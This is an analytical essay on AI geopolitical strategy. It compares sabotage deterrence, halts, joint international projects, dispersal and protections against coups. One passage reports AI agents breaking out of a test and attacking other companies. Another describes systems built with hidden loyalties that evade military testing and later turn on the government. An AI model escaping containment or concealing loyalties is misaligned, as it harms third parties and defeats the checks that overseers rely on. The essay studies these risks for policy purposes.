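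Physical attacks would be difficult too. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could recognize in flight as non-nuclear.

The RAND critics also questioned whether sabotage would deter anyone even if it worked. A government whose project is successfully sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by giving the project up, so a government facing that threat may as well continue.

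Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to continue. The government would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it still continued and refused to talk, others would know that it was hostile and could consider "sober next steps".

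But if losing the project isn't enough to deter a government, those next steps must threaten something worse. MIRI's essay describes this as a shift from denial, which makes an action less likely to succeed, to punishment, which makes a government regret it even if it succeeds. Threats of punishment are usually more likely than denial to cause escalation. They might have to be severe to outweigh the prospect of ruling the world, or the fear of being ruled by someone else.

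### The risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target can deter the saboteur. In 2018, the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and do nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines can work. If such a threat protects American power plants from Chinese hackers, it may also protect the plants that supply American data centres, and MAIM depends on those plants remaining vulnerable.

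The RAND critics feared the opposite mistake. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which might create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM relies on striking first, which nuclear deterrence made futile. The critics also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They regard sabotage as self-defence, because the real coercion comes from whoever seeks total dominance. They also argue that most of the danger comes from the race itself. Governments that feared for their survival would attack anyway, probably in a panic. An agreed escalation ladder would at least encourage them to start small and leave time to talk.

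The ladder would probably be safer than a race with no understanding about sabotage, but it may not be safer than every alternative, because a public commitment to attack is embarrassing to abandon. Iran is also an easy case because it has no nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival, but they add that Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

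Delaney puts numbers on the argument:

- a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence
- if so, a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months
- if so, a 60% chance that the United States will back down

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that events unfold as MAIM predicts. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. War would be most likely in this case, though not every such confrontation would lead to one, since the attacks might only be cyberattacks. In the remaining 58% of cases, China either sees no mortal threat or doesn't delay American AI by much.

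According to Delaney, whether MAIM is better than an unopposed American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much researchers learning to control AI would benefit from extra time, and how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States. Delaney thinks reasonable people can differ greatly on these questions and doesn't offer a single answer.

### Protecting data centres instead

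Some of MAIM's critics at RAND have since proposed almost the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other and monitor its progress closely, while hiding, dispersing and defending its own data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making American AI infrastructure more resilient, so that an enemy has less reason to attack it.

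Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable to attack, to deter countries from racing. The RAND writers want to protect them so that rivals are less tempted to strike. Which approach is wiser depends on how quickly a country could gain a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no country gets a chance to overpower the rest. If he is wrong, a country with well-protected data centres could complete a bid for supremacy without its rivals being able to stop it.

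Suppose that promising not to attack lowers the chance of a catastrophic war by 5 percentage points. If the promise also raises the chance of rival domination by 20 points, it is worthwhile only for someone whose d_r is below 0.25. If it raises that chance by only 2 points, as Mazarr might expect, it is worthwhile for anyone whose d_r is below 2.5, including people who think domination is twice as bad as a catastrophe. Mazarr could therefore dread Chinese rule as much as MAIM's proponents do and still favor the promise.

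The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mazarr expected a series of smaller emergencies, such as AI systems causing harm without being told to, and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face fits that description. But Amodei's report that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer makes a long, gradual transition look less likely.

### Whose independence?

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that powerful states will refuse to be dominated. They don't argue that domination is wrong, and their case doesn't need that premise. Someone who saw no harm in domination could still support MAIM, because a bid for supremacy might start a war or end in loss of control. Someone who thought domination was as bad as extinction could support it because it keeps any one country from ruling the rest. Support for MAIM therefore puts no useful limit on either d_r or d_f.

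MAIM protects states from foreign domination if they can fight back, but it does not protect people living under autocracies from their own governments. China would keep its independence because it could damage American data centres, whether or not its government represents the Chinese people. The Chinese Communist Party would hold as much unchecked power over its citizens as before. Wildeford and Delaney consider this a drawback, since preserving today's balance of power means giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

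Countries without strong AI programmes or cyberweapons would gain some protection from the balance. If neither Washington nor Beijing could overpower the other, a country such as Brazil could threaten to take its business from one to the other, and neither could dictate to it as easily as a sole winner could. This protection would last only while the two competed. If they agreed on which countries could have advanced chips, Brazil could no longer gain anything by threatening to switch.

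The nonproliferation rules make such an agreement more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large stocks of chips from "rogue actors" and leave decisions about dangerous AI to more responsible states. Keeping chips from terrorists is sensible, but someone has to decide which governments are responsible. In practice, the governments that make the chips and can sabotage data centres would decide, and they could attack a project in a weaker country with little fear of retaliation.

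On Pettit's account, stopping a country from seizing supremacy does not dominate it. But a state that could decide, without answering to anyone, that another country's data centre is a threat and then disable it would dominate that country. Published rules and inspectors who served all countries would reduce that power. However, MAIM most needs rules that prevent war between the great powers, and those can work without giving anyone else a say.

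Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect sabotage to hold superintelligence back forever. They hope that AI will make rival states rich enough to relax and trade, and that governments will then build a superintelligence together, slowly and with very little tolerance for risk, under the supervision of many countries and with an agreement to share the benefits. They do not say which countries would supervise or whether the others could stop the project. If only the United States and China controlled the superintelligence, neither would dominate the other, but together they would have a decisive advantage over every other country. A share of the benefits would make those other countries richer without giving them any control over the superintelligence.

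## What do plans to halt, share or disperse advanced AI give up?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want their own side to win, and Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to hold each other back with threats. Other strategists reject both ideas. Some want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, some want several countries to build it together, and some want AI and defensive technology to spread so widely that nobody can overpower everyone else.

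### An off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out MIRI's case for a halt. They think that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, humanity will by default lose control of it and probably die out. They want governments to prepare an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments using it would first take emergency measures against any AI already causing harm, then impose a pause of months or years, and then a moratorium that might last decades. Few governments want a halt now, so Barnett and Scher mainly ask them to keep the option open.

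MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that governments need not wait for a smaller disaster as a warning, because there may not be one. Researchers could still use narrow AI systems on problems in biology and medicine during a long moratorium.

Barnett and Scher also explain why they oppose an American crash programme. It would have to stay ahead of China, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid a war, and keep improving its AI despite limits on hardware and software. It would also have to keep control of the AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid an authoritarian takeover at home. If it had a 90% chance of doing each of these seven things (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, it would have a less than 50% chance of doing them all.

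They rate the risks of four possible paths. "Lock-in" here means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a global dictatorship.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

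A halt rates at least as well as every alternative in every column. Anyone who accepts these ratings and ignores the benefits of AI should favour a halt, whatever weight they give to domination. But these ratings hold only if governments can achieve a halt, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult.

### Who would enforce it?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the treaty that MIRI's researchers propose. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

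The treaty would also ban some research, because a limit on computing power alone would soon be useless. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match today's best models with less than a two-hundredth of the computing power.

Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips from supply-chain records, electricity use and whistleblowers' reports. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips. They would also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. The United States and China could each check the other independently. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that nobody could verify a moratorium, and these measures address that objection in much more detail than earlier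 calls for a pause did.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They could admit other powerful countries, but Scher and colleagues think a small council could change the rules more easily. A country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and might face sanctions and visa bans. If it kept working towards superintelligence, council members could take steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project, and the halt would then depend on the same kind of sabotage as MAIM.

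Scher and colleagues don't think a halt can leave these countries alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A ban on superintelligence that applied equally to everyone might not dominate anyone, but the council is harder to defend because two governments could change the limits, approve one country's training run and refuse another's, and decide that a third country had broken the rules. A country such as Brazil would have no seat unless those two governments offered it one.

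Even so, the council would hold much less power than the owner of a superintelligence. The United States and China can already impose sanctions and attack data centres, so the treaty would mainly give them better information and a legal justification for doing so. Neither could easily use the council against the other, but both could use it against a weaker country if they agreed.

Barnett and Scher propose to limit this power by having many countries enforce the halt and by holding the United States and China to the same rules as everyone else. They leave open whether the American government, the UN Security Council or a coalition should control the off switch. If Washington controlled it alone, it could shut down other countries' AI while keeping its own. If the Security Council controlled it, each of the five permanent members could veto a halt it disliked.

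The halt could also increase governments' power over their own citizens. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse its power to monitor chips and track researchers. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it.

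The treaty that Scher and colleagues designed in 2025 mostly restricts the development of new models and lets people continue to use existing AI. They warned that once existing AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors. The treaty may therefore already be too weak, and governments that began a halt now might need to monitor many more people than it requires.

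*A Narrow Path* proposes preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years and using the time to develop ways to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that stays under human control. It calls for countries to coordinate the halt, arguing that it would be dangerous for one country to impose it on the rest. This preference suggests that the plan gives some weight to the risk of friendly domination, but doesn't show how much.

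Suppose a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, and racing would not lead to anyone's domination. The halt is then worthwhile only if living under its enforcers and waiting for AI's benefits are together less than 8% as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who expects a halt to cut the risk from 80% to 10% could accept it even if these downsides were up to 70% as bad. MIRI's researchers are pessimistic enough that they could think the council would be quite oppressive and still want it. If racing would also lead to domination, the case for a halt is stronger, especially for people who give domination a high weight.

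### Slowing down together

Many people who build AI now want governments to be able to slow it down. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies in July 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to pace development so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

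A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) reported that it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want governments to have these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Because preparing the tools requires giving up little, we can infer almost nothing from a signature about how someone weighs domination against catastrophic risk. The letter could be signed both by someone who would slow down only to avoid near-certain extinction and by someone who wanted to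 stop tomorrow.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a much more detailed plan for slowing down. The project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and in July 2026 it published a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course "Plan A". The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, summarizes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

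1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each other's auditors can inspect.
3. Companies in several countries train more capable AI, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human minds. People use these AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to make stronger ones safe.
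5. In about 2040, if everyone is very confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy.

Kokotajlo's group doesn't want to wait much longer than this, mainly because treaties tend to collapse. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. China might also hide 1.5% of its chips, and the group estimates that a secret project using them could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, ever smaller projects will become dangerous. The group also describes a longer halt, "Plan S", which one of the scenario's authors says might be even better.

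If nobody works out how to control stronger AI, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he does not expect researchers to solve these problems in time.

Plan A would give other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He thinks including them isn't strictly necessary, since they can do little with AI by themselves. They would be better off than under most alternatives, but would have to rely on the goodwill of two governments.

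Even the United States and China would have few rules for settling disputes. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical review, points out that in the scenario, countries ban a training method when a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", thinks it unsafe. They bargain under a threat called mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's AI chips if it is willing to lose its own. The reviewer worries that a country whose economy depended less on AI might carry out this threat to gain an advantage. As with MAIM, experts could disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify an attack.

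A co-writer of the plan replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited critics to suggest a better one. He argued that Plan A would leave advanced AI in the hands of more companies and countries, and would let the public see how they trained it. Another commenter doubted that this would last, since governments strong enough to carry out Plan A could also carry out one without the protections for everyone else. The co-writer answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a consortium of governments is "way less bad than a single global dictator".

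The last step raises the problem of the kind master again. If AIs had the final say over nuclear weapons, people would be subject to their power however well the AIs behaved. If people could take that power back by an agreed procedure, the AIs would be more like Bob, who holds the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard on her instructions. But an AI that people could easily overrule would be less able to stop a president from launching the missiles.

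An American who chooses Plan A gives up the chance to win and accepts some risk that China will cheat. Suppose that racing leads to catastrophe 30% of the time, American domination 50% of the time, and Chinese domination 10% of the time, while Plan A leads to catastrophe 15% of the time and Chinese domination 20% of the time. Even for someone who sees no harm in American domination, Plan A is better unless Chinese domination is more than 1.5 times as bad as a catastrophe. If inspections are so poor that Plan A leads to Chinese domination 60% of the time, that threshold falls to 0.3 times as bad. The case for Plan A therefore depends much more on how well inspections work than on an unusual view of domination.

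### Owning it together

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for sharing control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

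The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up its veto because it expected America and its allies to outvote it. But the veto would also have let it break the rules and block its own punishment. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Russell wanted the West to impose this kind of international control by threatening war.

Any joint AI project faces the same difficulty, because a veto that protects a country from the other members also shields it from the rules. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a compromise modelled on Intelsat, the international organization that ran early communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea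 and Germany. They would ban frontier AI training outside the project, pay companies to develop AGI for it, and eventually build superintelligence.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any decision, but any four of the other eight founders could stop it from making a major one.

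These votes would be worth little if the United States could seize the project after AGI arrived. MacAskill therefore wants half the data centres to be outside the United States and the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. On Pettit's account, this is much better protection than a promise, because the other founders could stop the United States from using the AI against them. They would lose that protection if the United States secretly copied the weights or disabled the switches.

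Countries outside the founding group would have less protection. If they stopped training frontier models, they would get access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10% stake in the project reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that stake would be divided equally and half by population, so India would get about 1% of the project unless it bought more. Countries that refused to stop would be shut out of AI-related trade. MacAskill admits that his choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but accepts it because he thinks the likely alternative is one country deciding everything.

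Sharing control of advanced AI doesn't necessarily slow its development. MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He expects this to bring AGI sooner, but thinks a large lead would let the project pause when it needed to. Anyone who agrees with MIRI that nobody knows how to control superintelligence would find this plan nearly as dangerous as an American race.

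MacAskill also worries that a joint project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that incompetence might lead to an AI takeover. If he accepts a higher risk of catastrophe to prevent one country from controlling superintelligence, his choice implies a lower limit on d_f, the weight on friendly domination. Suppose a joint project adds 2 points to the risk of catastrophe and cuts the chance of American domination from 80% to 30%. The joint project is then worthwhile only for someone whose d_f is at least 0.04. But he thinks a joint project might also have a larger lead and more time for safety. If it lowers the risk of catastrophe overall, his choice implies no lower limit.

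In another proposal, MacAskill suggests that the United States promise in advance to pause for one month when a panel of experts decides that AI is about to start improving explosively. Countries that also paused could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds, and protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still have the final say.

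MacAskill wants the convention to meet late enough for leaders to take the danger seriously, but before one country becomes far stronger than the rest. Other countries could still bargain at that point by refusing to supply essential equipment or, in the extreme, by threatening nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner would make his offer after they had lost this leverage. Even an early treaty might become unenforceable once the United States had superintelligence, so MacAskill suggests the delegates could agree to continue development through an international project. A one-month pause leaves very little time to settle all this, although the convention could extend it.

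### Keeping AI dispersed

Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group enormous power and hope the group will use it well. In "My techno-optimism", he proposes "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. Developers would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central protector, such as better air filtration, faster vaccines, secure software and tools for checking information.

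Buterin also reported nine social-media polls that asked people whether they would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by a single group, such as a company, government or multinational body. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and in seven of them by at least two to one. He suggested that an outright ban on the most advanced AI research might therefore be more popular than licensing a few developers.

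The polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The respondents chose to take part, and followers of a co-founder of Ethereum, a system designed to work without a central authority, probably distrust monopolies more than most people do. The polls also forced a choice between two options, so people could not choose several competing developers or a monopoly with strong checks on its power.

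The results also don't measure how bad the respondents thought domination was compared with a catastrophe. They show only that most respondents thought a monopoly was worse than a ten-year delay. Someone who thinks the delay would be 1% as bad as a catastrophe might choose it even if their d_f was only slightly above 0.01. But the polls suggest that some people who fear an American monopoly would also object to an international one like Baruch's authority.

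MIRI's researchers think dispersal would be extremely dangerous. If companies release powerful models for anyone to download, terrorists can use them too, and Barnett and Scher argue that biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that defenders may lose even if they have the advantage in the long run. For example, AI might eventually help engineers secure every power grid, but attackers could get the same AI before the engineers finish. Having many developers also makes racing more likely, since each may fear that the others will overtake it if it pauses out of caution.

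Buterin replies that defenders would have advanced AI too. In his 2025 response to an earlier AI Futures Project scenario, *AI 2027*, he objected that its leading AI became almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improved. If AI can cure most diseases, he argued, it should also help people detect and resist engineered ones. This is a good objection to forecasts in which only the attackers improve, but it doesn't show that cities would install the filters or that vaccines would arrive in time.

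Buterin is less confident about racing. He thinks the balance some people hope for, in which many competing superintelligences hold one another in check, may be unstable. He bases this partly on how hard it has been to keep Ethereum decentralized.

The better the defences work, the less weight someone must give to domination to favour dispersal. Suppose that licensing a few developers leads to catastrophe 10% of the time and domination 60% of the time, while dispersal leads to catastrophe 15% of the time and domination 10% of the time. Dispersal is then better only if domination is more than a tenth as bad as catastrophe. If the defences fail and dispersal leads to catastrophe 30% of the time, domination must be more than 40% as bad. But if they work so well that dispersal is no more likely than licensing to lead to catastrophe, anyone who dislikes domination at all should prefer dispersal.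 Buterin is optimistic about defence, so his support for dispersal does not prove that he gives domination an unusually high weight.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin considered what to do if defence was not enough. He would first make people legally liable for harm caused by AI. If that failed, he would consider a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not let one country continue while stopping another.

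This gives the people in charge less power than MIRI's council would have, because they could stop everyone's AI but not Brazil's alone. But as the critic of Plan A pointed out about destroying chips, the country that relied least on AI would lose least, and might want a pause for that reason.

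## What protection do the plans offer those who would live under the winner?

The winner of an AI race would hold power over its defeated rival, its own citizens and countries that never took part. Most strategists promise these people some protection. Pettit's account of domination suggests testing each promise by whether the people it protects could enforce it themselves, by voting, going to court or withholding something the winner needs. If they couldn't, they would depend on the winner's goodwill.

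### The chain of command

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of American AI. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps working for the Pentagon as Boeing does. The government would keep the military uses of superintelligence for itself, and companies would sell civilian products once the danger had passed.

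He wants this partly because he doesn't trust chief executives with superintelligence. He thinks one of them could overthrow the government without the help of the company's employees, since AI would have taken over most of their work. He points out that the armed forces could already seize power, but that the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept them in check for hundreds of years. He would also involve Congress, which he says knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

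Americans can enforce some of these limits by voting or going to court. But Aschenbrenner himself complains that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks on such a project would operate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the same idea, argues that the traditional checks were not designed for so much concentrated power. It recommends something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. That is an odd model, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anybody else's agreement. In practice, presidents are restrained partly by needing other people to carry out the order.

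### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine what could happen once AI can do those people's jobs. They describe three routes to power:

1. A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone. The coup no longer needs human support, so nobody can stop it by refusing to take part.
2. The head of an AI company builds systems that are secretly loyal to that person. The army tests them, finds nothing wrong and deploys them, and they later turn on the government.
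3. A few officials or executives get sole access to AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. They use it to gain more and more power until they can stage a coup.

Sole access would also help with the other methods. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a president could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive could use its research skills to hide a secret loyalty so well that nobody else could detect it. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

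Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best AI with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Some of these safeguards pass Pettit's test better than others. If the people who run a project are the only ones enforcing its rules, everyone else has to trust them. Sharing gives other people some way to resist. If Congress and the courts had AI as good as the president's, they would have a better chance of noticing a plan to get round the Constitution. If the army bought its drones from three companies, one dishonest executive could not control them all.

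### One project or several?

Aschenbrenner's merger would make it harder to keep several independent suppliers. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, weigh this drawback against the benefits of a single project, which would give spies fewer targets and might stop Western companies from racing one another. Its effect on the race with China is uncertain, because faster American progress might widen the lead enough to ease the pressure, or might lead China to speed up too. In the summary published by Forethought, they tentatively guess that a single project would be bad because it would concentrate power. They are unsure enough that they think it is more useful to make either arrangement work better than to campaign for one of them.

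Their uncertainty makes sense, because the answer depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a merger lowered the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raised the chance of an American dictatorship by 10 points. The merger would be worthwhile only if the dictatorship were less than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner replies that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own. But a company can also act as a check by refusing to cooperate. In 2026 the Pentagon sanctioned Anthropic. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the sanctions retaliation for the company's refusal to let its models be used to develop fully autonomous weapons and spy on Americans. A court blocked the sanctions while the case continued. But one company's refusal achieves little if others will supply the government. According to the Center for American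 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

### What a democracy should forbid itself

Amodei would rather put limits into law than rely on companies to refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranks those he fears might use AI to seize power or oppress people. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He writes that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

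He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds it harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly.

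AI could make gaps in existing law much more dangerous. Amodei thinks the Constitution would probably allow the American government to record every conversation in a public place. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment. These would protect citizens much better than a promise because citizens could enforce them in court, as long as the government still obeyed the courts.

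His safeguards against AI companies are weaker. He wants people to watch the companies closely, and suggests that the companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, manipulate public opinion through their products, or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. They might also write these promises into their corporate governance. That would help only if someone outside the company could enforce the promises, and the people who use its chatbot have no vote on its board.

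The ban on surveillance and propaganda at home doesn't protect foreigners. Amodei also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity. A taboo could shame a winner that cared about its reputation, but no foreign court could arrest the leaders of a country with a decisive advantage.

This matters a lot for d_f, the weight on friendly domination, because the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. Suppose living under an unchecked American superintelligence would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe for everyone, so that d_f is 0.2. If new laws fully protected Americans but nobody else, d_f would fall only to about 0.19, counting everyone equally. Protecting an alliance of a billion people would reduce it to about 0.18. Foreigners would also benefit indirectly, since a government accountable to its voters is probably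 less dangerous than a dictator, but they could not enforce that protection themselves.

### A gift, a contract or a right

Several strategists offer other countries a share of AI's benefits. The protection this gives depends on whether the share is a gift, a contract or a right. A giver can stop giving at any time. Under a contract, each side can penalize the other for a breach, usually by going to court or withholding its own part of the bargain. A country with a right can claim its share even if it has nothing to offer in return, and someone other than the supplier can enforce the claim.

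The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is one of the more generous offers. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would use export controls to prevent outsiders from undermining the arrangement. Members would accept limits on themselves, which the 2024 version of Amodei's exchange of benefits for support did not require. But a poor country could do little if the members shared less than they promised.

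Aschenbrenner would offer most countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not developing it themselves. But a country does its part early, while the American-led coalition has to keep its promises indefinitely. Once the country has fallen far behind, it has little left to withhold if the coalition breaks those promises, so the benefits in effect depend on the coalition's goodwill.

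Aschenbrenner's model for close allies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He hopes a similar pact would provide checks on the use of superintelligence. The history of the Quebec Agreement shows that such a pact may offer little protection once one partner needs the other less. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Two years later Britain gave up its say over when America could use the bomb.

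### The withdrawal of June 2026

A case from 2026 shows how quickly a government can cut off access to AI. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for selected organizations working on cyberdefence, had fewer. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, in any country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for everyone. Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

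The letter gave no details of the threat, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said a trusted partner had found a technique that bypassed Fable's safeguards and could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

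The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a confidential type of letter that tells one company it needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it applied to citizens of every foreign country unless they were permanent residents of the United States. It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

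Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Its staff included Canadians working from Canada, according to TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It asked the court to cancel the order but dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether the order was legal.

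Anthropic and the government settled the matter by negotiation. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it trained a new filter to block the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. Officials also had a commercial reason to settle, because a long ban might have damaged confidence in American AI. On June 26 they let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 they lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos remained limited to approved organizations based in the United States while Anthropic negotiated access for its foreign partners, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

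This was a mild case of interference, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor, and the ban lasted less than three weeks. But the government needed only legal power over the company that ran the model, not a decisive advantage, to cut off users all over the world. If there had been a single national project and no competitor, a hospital in Brazil that relied on its AI would have had no alternative.

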